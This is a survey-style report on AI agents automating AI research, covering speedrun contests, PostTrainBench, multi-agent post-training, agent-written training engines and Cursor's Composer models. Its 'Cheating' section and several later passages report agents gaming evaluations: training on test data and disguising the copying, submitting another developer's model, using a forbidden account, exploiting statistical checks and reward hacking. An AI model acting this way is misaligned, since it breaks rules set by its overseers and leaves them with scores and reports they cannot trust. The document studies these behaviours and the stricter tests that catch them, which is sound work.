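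Some commenters compared autoresearch to older automated searches over model designs. Karpathy replied that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments (Fortune, 2026). The loop also works outside AI. The software developer Simon Willison describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of it to speed up the company's template software, which ran 53% faster after about 120 automated experiments.

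In June 2026, the company Recursive published results from a more elaborate system. It follows many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks each gain for cheating and luck before accepting it. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new records on three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nanochat for five minutes on one processor | Loss, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
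| Train another small model, nanoGPT, to a set loss | Time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 low-level programs for AI processors | Score, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

A public collaboration of several dozen people and hundreds of their agents set the previous nanochat record. Their solution takes roughly 1.3 times as long to train as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result. On nanoGPT, where human contestants had been lowering the record for months, Recursive's gain was only about 3%. As in Anthropic's test, the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement other people have left.

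Recursive also started its system from a much more basic version of nanochat, and the system still narrowly beat the collaboration's best result. Recursive points out that this doesn't prove the system discovered what it used independently, because its language models may already know published techniques.

### Old ideas and careful experiments

The company Prime Intellect tested how inventive agents are by cutting off their internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 AI models on a version of the nanoGPT contest, in which the agent has to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss in as few steps as possible. The gains come mostly from the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. The agents started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry takes 2,600.

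Each agent had eight processors, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. To claim a record, an agent had to use its recipe to train a model eight times from fixed random starting points, known as seeds. The models' average loss had to be below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

| AI model | Best after 24 hours | Final best | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
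|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps | 2,726 steps | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

If every step uses the same amount of compute, Fable 5's recipe has a compute multiplier of about 1.2 over the starting recipe. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and took more than a week to remove another 284, which fits the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect generally continued only the most promising of at least three runs.

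Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but they differed more in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or rejected an idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 lost a useful change twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds, and they retested ideas that had failed earlier whenever the recipe changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

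Kimi K3 ran into a misleading proxy metric when it used a quick simulation to improve one calculation inside the optimizer. It found settings that looked almost perfect in the simulation, but the loss was slightly worse in a real training run, so it revised its theory. The real run took little compute because the model being trained was so small.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest. A speedrun rewards small, reliable gains, so an agent has little reason to spend days on an idea that will probably fail.

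How much the lack of new ideas matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at recombining known methods could do much of the research. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that two large changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency, an agent could make hundreds of small improvements and still miss most of the progress.

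### Post-training a small model

Agents have more to decide in post-training, because they must choose the data and the training method as well as improve the code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a widely used test of this work. An agent receives a pretrained model and must raise its score on one benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia processor for data centres. The agent gets no starter code or training data.

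The four pretrained models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correctly formed requests to other software). An agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. An AI judge looks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the score of the original pretrained model.

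In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write Python functions. It wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test and began training on about 203,000 others. The first training attempt hit a time limit after nearly six hours, less than half finished. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, fixed a missing configuration file and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

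In the original results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 23.2%. Before post-training, the models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Agents had improved quickly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released six months earlier, scored 9.9%.

Much of the gain was shallow, though, because untrained models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored 18.1%. The researchers therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models the right format, and to find further gains much harder.

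Agents beat the models' developers on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, while Google's version scored 67%. Google had trained its version for a wide range of uses, whereas the agent trained the model only for this benchmark.

Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the same agent often trained on this benchmark's test questions. The public dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test, and the agent frequently failed to notice. The judge resets the runs it catches, so the 89% should come from a clean run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

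### Cheating

Other violations look less like accidents. A later audit of the PostTrainBench runs found 23 cases across five agents:

- Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training data, and in one case it changed the names of the functions, which made the copying harder to see.
- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them.
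- Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a usable model. It then submitted the developer's own post-trained version, and admitted this in a comment in its code.

In an earlier run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade it to generate training data with an OpenAI account meant only for scoring. More than four hours later, it used the account to generate training data. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's context window.

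Cheating also makes it hard to measure newer models. In early trials for *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very different results from run to run or trained on test data, so they used the older Opus 4.6 instead. A high PostTrainBench score from a recent model is therefore weak evidence of ability until somebody has checked the data it used for training.

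Stricter tests can prevent much of this. Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments exploited the number of samples to pass its statistical check, so it fixed the seeds and the checking program. An AI monitor then produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating. Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task in which an agent has 24 hours to improve a program that trains a small language model. The organisers then run the program from scratch on fixed seeds and score the resulting model on data the agent has never seen, so memorising answers or submitting an existing model would not work.

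### Agents that stick to their first plan

Agents also lose points through poor organisation. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log to help plan the next attempt. GPT-5.4's average score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

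Yu and colleagues then removed one set of procedures at a time and tested GPT-5.4 on one of the four pretrained models:

| Procedures available | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 32.6% |
| All except data preparation | 29.1% |
| None | 26.7% |
| All except logging and planning | 24.1% |
| All except evaluation | 24.0% |
| All except training | 20.2% |

The agent did worse with three of the incomplete sets of procedures than with no procedures. Either the procedures rely heavily on one another, or scores vary a lot between runs. The failures were mundane. Without the log, for example, the agent lost track of which model it should evaluate, and the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%. Even with all the procedures, the agent kept only 7 improvements from 111 rounds of training and evaluation.

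People wrote the procedures, so part of the gain comes from human experience and is close to ordinary automation.

Lim and colleagues examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, distinguishing between carrying out a strategy and changing it. A strategy is the training method, the source of the data and the order of the training stages. Agents chose one before they had seen any results, and the choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set. Agents changed strategy in only 74 of the 3,557 cases (2.1%) in which they followed one training run with another.

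To find out why, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose the models it trained. Across three benchmarks, this help raised the share of the gap Opus closed between the untrained model and the developer's version from 49% to 75%. Opus still kept to its strategy, accepting all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details but none of the 21 about changing strategy.

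More thinking didn't solve the problem either. In the best run on competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer. A single instruction from a person helped much more. When Lim and colleagues stopped runs midway and told the agent to switch strategy, its final score was up to 17 points higher than when it continued alone from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent could carry out the better strategy but needed a person to choose it.

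### Four agents and 104 hours

A more recent experiment gave stronger agents far more time and computing power. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight processors. The agents had 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, into a good general assistant. They could use public data and read the web, but they could not call or download other models. People gave them no research advice.

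The agents worked to improve results on six tasks: mathematics, logic, coding, knowledge, following instructions and acting in several steps. Zhou and colleagues also prepared six matching tasks that they hid from the agents.

| Model | Average on the known tasks | Average on the secret tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official instruct version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
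| Official reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the official instruct version, the one trained to follow instructions, with differences well within the margin of error. The secret tasks make it unlikely that the agents had merely memorised answers. This result is much stronger than the 89% on function calling, because a single model had to improve on everything at once.

It did much better than the official version on the task that required acting in several steps, and much worse at logic. Without the action task, it would have trailed the official version by about four points in the measurements made during the campaign. The official reasoning version, which writes out its thinking before answering, remained far ahead.

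During the campaign, one agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, which is how the evaluator ran it on most tasks. Reinforcement learning did not fix this at first, because the model picked tokens partly at random during training and so rarely got stuck. The agent then had the model always choose the most likely token in a quarter of its training attempts. Repetitive answers then scored zero, and the model learned to avoid them.

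With this change and a new set of problems, the agent's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Within six hours, the other three agents had copied the idea. The team later averaged the parameters of several agents' models and trained the averaged model on its own best answers.

All of these are known methods, and the starter code already included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and averaging. But the agents moved from one method to the next without a person's help, and Lim and colleagues would count such moves as changing strategy. The newer model may explain this, but so may the longer time, the starter code or the example of teammates. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

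The agents were less flexible about data. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked solutions as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. One agent later tried different data but dropped it when the new model scored lower. The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. The average score on the known tasks reached about 60 within a day, then rose only about seven points over the remaining three days. Zhou and colleagues think the shared starting point explains part of the slowdown.

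The campaign also provides some evidence on whether labour can replace compute. It cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own reasoning made up 9%. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, and the processors were idle for lack of an agent less than 1% of the time, so faster agents would have saved almost nothing. About $8,000 went on the last six points, so agents with better judgement could have saved a lot.

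### An agent that rewrites another agent

Unlike these experiments, AIDE², from the company Weco, sets out to improve the agent that does the research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer agent rewrites the program of an inner agent. The inner agent then works on a range of research tasks with a fixed budget, and Weco scores it on private data. The outer agent sees the scores of all earlier versions before it writes the next one.

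The outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent on Gemini 3 Flash. Weco used the more capable model for the outer agent because testing a new version costs much more than proposing one. Both models stay the same throughout, so only the program around the inner model can improve, for example in how it searches for solutions or shortens its notes.

The system found seven successive improvements over eight days, according to the survey *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The gains carried over to four benchmarks that the system had not used to select them. The rate of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work, fell from 55% to 32%.

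The same outer agent made all the changes during those eight days, so the run was repeated optimisation with a fixed improver, in Liu and colleagues' terms. A separate Weco experiment comes closer to recursion. It puts the improved agents in the outer role and compares them with Weco's own human-developed agent.

This experiment tests part of the third link, the step from one tool to a better one. But in the full chain the better tool comes from a better model, and AIDE² never trains a language model to replace Claude or Gemini. Even a clear win for the improved agents would therefore leave the second link untested. The fixed models probably also limit how much the process can gain from better programs.

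### From small models to the frontier

Together, the tests are good evidence that more capable models are better at this kind of research. Claude's speedup on the same task rose from 3-fold to 52-fold, and successive Claude models scored higher on PostTrainBench. In Prime Intellect's contest, Fable 5 got much further than the older Opus 4.8. Liu and colleagues warned that a more capable agent may not be better at producing improvements, but more capable agents usually have been better on cheap, repeatable jobs with a clear score.

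It is less clear that the improvements agents find would help a frontier model. Karpathy's changes carried over beyond the model used to find them, but an Anthropic experiment was less encouraging. The company gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak model. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells. Prime Intellect also has no strong conviction that the methods from its contest would work in real training.

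Scale also changes the research process, because a company can't afford to test a frontier model as often as agents can test small ones. Zhou and colleagues' agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations in just over four days. An agent working on a frontier model must make decisions from a few expensive results, and the small tests hardly measure that skill. In Prime Intellect's contest, for example, the stronger agents owed much of their success to repeating cheap experiments.

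People also chose the goal, the score and the budget in every test. Even in the safety experiment, where the agents designed all the experiments, Anthropic's researchers picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. No single score captures what a frontier company's next model should be able to do, and Microsoft AI's mistake with its science-heavy data shows how much harm a poor substitute can do.

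None of the agents went beyond what leading developers already knew how to do. The team of agents in Zhou and colleagues' study trained a model that matched a small one Alibaba had released more than a year earlier. Much of the agents' training data consisted of answers from stronger models, which is a cheap way to catch up. The model they trained also could not take over the research from Claude Opus 5.5. When Yu and colleagues used a model with 35 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as that model has, as the agent in their own experiments, it did poorly.

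## Reports from larger training runs

In 2026, four groups described agents working on larger or more realistic jobs than those in the small controlled tests. The agents post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters, helped pretrain another from scratch, wrote the software that runs training, and prepared practice tasks for a commercial coding model.

### Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model

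*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that worked for several weeks without human help after people set it up. It entered the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, a public contest in which everyone starts from the same Nemotron model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles. The model must work out each puzzle's hidden rule, such as a way of changing a string of bits, and apply it.

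The system runs in rounds:

1. Before the first round, people prepare a reference workspace. It contains the starting model and tested code for building data, training and evaluation. It stays the same throughout.
2. Eight identical workers each take a copy of the workspace. One trains with the original recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, for example to the data mixture or the learning rate. They edit the code, start training jobs, repair failures and write up their scores. Workers remember nothing from earlier rounds.
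3. A collector agent reads the eight reports, looks up the contest's public leaderboard and writes a summary in a fixed format.
4. A meta agent uses the summary to rewrite the search policy, which is the set of instructions for the next eight workers. The policy lists the best settings so far, the kinds of change to explore and the dead ends to avoid. The meta agent can change only this policy. It must also follow some higher rules, which it can read but not edit.

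Shi and colleagues first organized their agents like a human research team. One agent prepared data, another trained the model, and a third evaluated it, each building on the others' unfinished work. By their account, random variation accumulated along with the intended changes and made it impossible to compare recipes. Zhou and colleagues' four agents did well while copying one another's ideas, but the model they trained was small enough to evaluate often. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that one of their training attempts costs a thousand times as much as one in the smallest public experiments.

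The best scores in each round were:

| Round | What the workers tried | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (the reference workspace) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the gains and measuring chance variation | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

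The best human entry scored 0.87. On 1 June 2026, the system ranked 8th among about 4,000 entries and had closed six sevenths of the gap between the starting workspace and the best entry.

The last two gains on the leaderboard were only 0.01 each. By round 2, chance variation was large enough that the system no longer relied on small gains in its internal score, so luck may explain part of the later progress. The comparison with people is also rough, because Shi and colleagues don't report how much computing power the other contestants used, and many of them probably had AI help too.

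### A proxy that stopped working

The workers calculated the internal score, a proxy metric, on their own test puzzles. In the first two rounds, it rose together with the leaderboard score. In round 3, the workers concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest and its accuracy had long been stuck at about 0.65. They raised this accuracy to as much as 0.82, which pushed the overall internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

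The system then tried the opposite and gave equations less weight in training. The internal score for equations fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. Equations had therefore not been limiting the model's score in the contest.

The meta agent therefore rewrote the search policy to ask for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, instead of asking for higher internal scores. In round 4, the workers reduced the share of overrepresented puzzle types in the training data and used a reweighted score to choose which saved version of the model to submit. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86.

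Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But under the higher rules, the leaderboard already outranked the internal score, and a gap between the two was a signal to watch. The system itself detected the gap, ran the experiment that explained it and chose a remedy. It was still more flexible than the agents in Lim and colleagues' study, which rarely changed strategy. Giving one agent sole charge of strategy may have helped, but nobody has tested this separately.

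The system also depended on a trustworthy score from an outside leaderboard, which it could check after every round. A frontier company has no such leaderboard for the model it is about to build. Microsoft AI had to train two large models to learn that its small-model losses were misleading.

Shi and colleagues also used the system to post-train Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. These runs show that the agents can operate the whole process at those sizes, from preparing data to evaluating the result. But the contest has no human entries at those sizes to compare the resulting models with, so the runs don't establish whether the models are good.

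Even the 30-billion-parameter result is some way from frontier post-training. The contest covers one family of puzzles, while a commercial model has to improve at many things at once. Part of the early gain came from adjusting LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The improved Nemotron model did not take over as the agent, so the campaign tests only the first step, an agent improving another model. The result also comes from a single campaign with one starting model and one benchmark.

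### Why pretraining needs a different loop

A team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI used agents throughout a complete pretraining run. In three months, the team trained 801-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Training on 11.8 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, a thirtieth of the pretraining compute of MAI-Thinking-1.

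Research agents usually propose a change, try it, measure the result and keep what helps. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop cannot work for a full pretraining run, because a run takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours over several months. Most projects have the resources for only one. Even a partial experiment to isolate a single cause takes weeks of processor time, so most ideas are never fully tested.

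The result is also hard to measure. Pretraining should produce a model with a lot of headroom, or room to improve in post-training, and no single benchmark score measures this. A team can even raise the score while reducing headroom, either by mixing in fine-tuning examples too early or by narrowing the range of answers the model gives, which leaves less variety for reinforcement learning to learn from.

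A scaling ladder of small trial runs gives useful predictions if only size changes. But Cai and colleagues were changing the architecture, the data and the training software together, and they argue that testing all the combinations at small scale would cost as much as the real run.

They therefore replaced the single loop with smaller ones:

- Debugging loops look for the cause of something odd in the training records or the model's output. The test of a fix is whether the oddity goes away.
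- The headroom loop fine-tunes saved versions of the model to see how good they could become. The results guide changes to the recipe.
- Experience-to-metric loops take a job that experts used to do by feel, such as filtering web pages, and give it a score that an agent can try to raise.

All the loops share a searchable record of the project, which includes measurements, settings, code changes and failed ideas. The project used more than 130 versions of its training software, 106 settings fields and 1,053 data subsets. No person could read the whole record, and a team can easily waste weeks on a question that somebody has already answered.

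The team also did more training runs than the paper's title suggests. It ran two pilots before the main run and stopped them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Together, the pilots used about a third as many tokens as the main run.

### One fault from detection to verification

Each layer of 801 contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little, so training penalizes uneven loads. If the penalty is too strong, the experts become too similar.

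The team tracked MaxVio, which measures load imbalance among experts. By its usual definition, a value of 5 means that the busiest expert receives six times the average load. In the first pilot, the values were low in every layer, which suggested that the penalty was too strong. In the second pilot, the overall value looked normal, but agents that checked each layer separately found large and lasting imbalances in layers 15 and 18.

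To find the cause, the agents compared the history of these measurements with the record of code changes and settings. They narrowed it down to a change in the penalty code that interacted badly with how the optimizer updated some parameters.

The team then cut the weight of the penalty a hundredfold, lowered the learning rate by a factor of more than five, and switched the routers to a different optimizer. For the main run, it also calculated the penalty over a whole batch of training data rather than over small pieces of it, and exempted some parameters from weight decay, which keeps parameters small.

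The fix was checked at 3 trillion tokens, when MaxVio in layer 15 was only about 5 in the main run but had passed 14 in the second pilot. But it was already rising in the main run and levelled off at a high value by about 6 trillion tokens, so the fix had mostly delayed the fault rather than removed it.

Benchmark scores also improved more slowly while the imbalance grew. Cai and colleagues suspect a connection, but to test it they would have to train the model again without the imbalance.

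The team ran a smaller comparison of the two ways to calculate the penalty. After about 600 billion tokens, the whole-batch method scored 48.28 and the small-piece method 48.52, a difference that means little with one run of each. The team chose the whole-batch method because its internal measurements were steadier.

Agents traced faults in the data in a similar way. When someone typed "deepseek" into a pilot model, it produced what looked like a secret access key, followed by the same configuration text over and over. Agents wrote programs to search all data subsets for similar patterns and found that the text came from badly cleaned configuration files in the code data. People decided which suspicious subsets to investigate first and approved the fix.

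Over the whole project, the team took about a month to resolve five faults that spanned data, software and training settings. Cai and colleagues report that, in their experience, such faults can take months to diagnose without the shared record, but they had no team working without agents for comparison.

### Measuring headroom and replacing intuition

To estimate headroom, the team fine-tuned each of several saved versions of the model on the same small dataset and then tested them. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens of training, the model's average benchmark score before fine-tuning stayed near 61. Over the same range, the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 for the earliest version to 66.8 for the latest. If the team had looked only at the scores before fine-tuning, it might have ended the stage early or changed a recipe that was still working.

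The two scores also ranked the 13 saved versions from the first stage differently. The version that scored highest before fine-tuning came third afterwards, and the one that scored highest after fine-tuning had been sixth. The team fine-tuned each version only once, so small differences between neighbouring versions may be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues also measure how quickly a model learns from fine-tuning. They fit the curve

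$$s(N) = b + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $s(N)$ is the score after $N$ steps of fine-tuning, $b$ is the score at the first measurement, taken after $N_0$ steps, and $k$ is the gain from ten times as many steps. On a function-calling benchmark, 801 started at 31.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.0. But 801 gained 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3, and finished ahead, 48.7 to 46.3. The team used this measure to compare finished models and has not yet used it to choose between versions during a run.

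Headroom measurements guided the changes between the first and second pilots, and between the second pilot and the main run. An agent that gets feedback this rarely has few chances to learn from its mistakes.

The loops for building data ran much faster. To make a classifier that detects advertising, for example, a person first defined the task and a strong AI model labelled a set of test pages. An agent then studied the errors and rewrote the labelling instructions, and the team trained a smaller model on the resulting labels. In three such projects, accuracy fell in the second version and rose in the third. The test set showed these drops, but it measures agreement with the strong model, not with people.

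Two other loops collected web pages. One searched for good websites by following links from known ones. The other wrote a crawler for each site and compared the number of pages retrieved with an outside estimate of the site's size.

Agents also made new training text. They turned about 220,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to public software, into tasks with automatic tests. Open-weight models from other developers attempted the tasks, and after filtering, the team had over 100 billion tokens of agents' work. Unlike Microsoft AI, the team used AI-written text in pretraining.

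One experiment measured the effect of a single improvement on its own. Mixing in a small share of long documents had halved the training speed, and an agent traced this to processors waiting for others with more work. Grouping documents that needed similar amounts of computation made training 2.26 times as fast in a test on 256 processors, with a similar loss curve. The speedup is large, but the test used the very long texts of the last training stage, which makes up 200 billion of the 11.8 trillion tokens.

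### How much of the improvement came from agents

The team used the average of 22 benchmarks to compare its three runs:

| Run | Average at 1 trillion tokens | Average at 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 47.78 | – |
| Second pilot | 51.96 | 56.48 |
| Main run | 56.83 | 59.94 |

The main run did slightly better after 1 trillion tokens than the second pilot after 3 trillion. If the models were the same size, that is a compute multiplier of about 3 over the team's earlier recipe.

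Cai and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one fix, because they changed the data and the training settings together. The main run had new question-and-answer data, a different mixture of sources, a different way of balancing the experts and many smaller changes. More question-and-answer data could by itself raise scores on question-based benchmarks. The team was also new, so its first pilot probably left more room for improvement than an experienced company's recipe would.

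The agents' share is even harder to determine. *No Second Run* treats the whole project, including its researchers, as the thing that improves itself. Agents did most of the searching and comparing, made 36 choices about which models to use in the data pipelines, and built many of the tools. People made many of the important decisions. They took the architecture from Qwen3-30B-A3B, defined the tasks for the classifiers, decided which data faults deserved attention and approved the repairs. They also reviewed cases in which an agent seemed to have cheated on its coding task. No similar team trained the same model with fewer agents, so nobody can tell how much slower or worse the project would have been with less help from them.

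The finished model performs well for its size. Before post-training, it averaged 73.1 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 66.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older model whose architecture it shares. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning also scored 73.1, and the slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 76.7. The order of the top models stayed the same after the team gave each model the same light fine-tuning.

After this fine-tuning, 801 had the highest average on four tests of agents' skills, even against models that had gone through full post-training. It averaged 58.4, compared with 50.2 for the runner-up, Recursive's coding model Flint. The lead depends on a single test, KernelBench, which measures how well models write fast programs for AI processors. Flint averaged slightly higher than 801 on the other three tests, 53.2 to 52.0.

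The project is therefore an example of catching up. A new team passed an older open model in three months, using that model's published architecture and text from other developers' models. The team's model did not pass the best open model of similar size in general ability, and models of this size are far behind the frontier. The shared record of faults and failed ideas may well make the team's next run better. That would be an improvement in the improver, in Liu and colleagues' terms, but the team has not yet done another run to measure it.

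### Training software written by an agent

*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison on a narrower task. It used agents to write complete training engines, the software that divides the work of training among processors. Developers commonly use a general engine such as Megatron-LM, which supports many kinds of model and machine. An engine for one model on one kind of machine can be simpler and faster, but developers rarely had time to write one for every model. Agents greatly reduce the work this takes.

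A person supplies a script that runs an existing engine, along with a description of the model and the hardware. The agent runs that engine once and records its intermediate results. It then writes a new engine from an empty folder, which must first reproduce those results bit for bit. One engine at this stage ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed.

In the next stage, the agent may rearrange the calculations as long as the model trains equally well. Test programs the agent cannot edit measure each new version in a real training run. The system keeps the versions that pass and undoes the others. Starting from an exact copy makes errors easier to find, because some mistakes in a training engine have no visible effect until a model has trained for a long time.

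He and colleagues also tested the system without some or all of these controls. With none of them, Claude Opus 5 made training faster by storing some of the optimizer's numbers less precisely, with no evidence that the model would still train as well. Another test kept the intermediate goals but removed the standard for training quality. The agent became too cautious about preserving exact results, and its engine got stuck at about 37% of the processors' rated speed, compared with 46% under the full system.

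With all the controls in place, the new engines beat the existing ones in all seven settings, by 4.7% to 33.2%. Four ordinary models on Nvidia processors gained about 5% to 9%, and a mixture-of-experts model gained 18%. The two models on Huawei processors gained 15.5% and 33.2%.

The evidence on training quality is strongest for smaller speed gains. He et al. tested three engines in long training runs. The engines were about 3%, 8% and 10% faster than the ones they replaced, and the resulting models' average benchmark scores were within one point of those of models trained on the existing engines. The agent took about ten hours to make the first engine faster than Megatron-LM and another two to three days to bring that engine to its final speed.

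A 10% faster engine has a compute multiplier of 1.1 on every run that uses it, which could save millions of dollars on a frontier training run. This work is also a clear case of ordinary automation, because Claude wrote most of the engines and none of the models they trained, which had 130 million to 16 billion parameters, went on to write a better engine.

These gains may shrink at the frontier. The tests used between 2 and 32 processors, while MAI-Thinking-1 used 8,192, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works for larger models. Frontier companies also work hard on their own training software. Microsoft AI had already made more than twenty optimisations, so an agent would probably find less waste there than it did in a general engine.

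### Cursor's models and their successors

In all these projects, the agents ran on one model and trained another, which never replaced the first. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, comes closer to recursion by using earlier versions of its coding model, Composer, to help train later ones.

*Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, by Jain, Warner and Zhai, describes how Composer 1.5 prepared practice environments for Composer 2. Each environment is a copy of a real software project in which the model can run code and attempt tasks. If something is missing or broken, the model wastes its attempts on repairs or faces a task it cannot solve, and the company pays for computing that teaches the model little.

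Two agents prepare each project. The first explores it, proposes ten commands that should work after a successful installation, and describes what each should produce. The second receives three of these commands and has to make them work, installing missing software and making stand-ins for missing files or databases. The system then compares the output with the descriptions. If the second agent fails five times, the system discards the project.

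In one experiment with a large blockchain project, the agent could not start a test application on its first attempt. On the next attempt it created a fake user account, and the application ran.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that includes setting up software, while Composer 1.5 scored 47.9%. Jain and colleagues conclude that Composer 2 will be better at preparing environments for its successor. But they do not report how much the model-prepared environments improved Composer 2, or how well it would have performed if people had prepared them.

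Greater computing power is an obvious alternative explanation for the gain. Cursor wrote in its April 2026 announcement of a partnership with SpaceX that Composer 1.5 had used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer, and that Composer 2 added further pretraining. It said that more compute had made each model more capable, and that its training efforts were "bottlenecked by compute".

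Later models take on more of the work. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in a conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), that everyone on the machine learning team has a group of agents and can start training runs from Slack. The agents launch experiments, review them and watch for problems. If a run breaks down, they can message or page a researcher, who might otherwise not notice for hours. Some researchers also leave agents to write difficult training problems or new tests.

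Composer 2.5 also supplies smaller models that judge answers and give rewards in training. Robinson expects a more capable main model to produce better judges, which will help train a more capable successor, but gives no measurement of this effect in the talk. The talk also describes a problem with this process that Cursor found while training a new model. Agents were searching a project's history for the finished solution, so Cursor now removes that history before running public tests.

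People still decide which problems matter, based partly on users' complaints and preferences. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Moonshot had already done the most expensive part of the training.

Cursor has since moved closer to the frontier. In July 2026, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, its first model trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026). SpaceX finished buying Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) called the newly released Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two could build together. The purchase also gave Cursor access to what it calls the world's largest fleet of AI processors. If its next models improve quickly, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from earlier models' help and how much from the extra compute.

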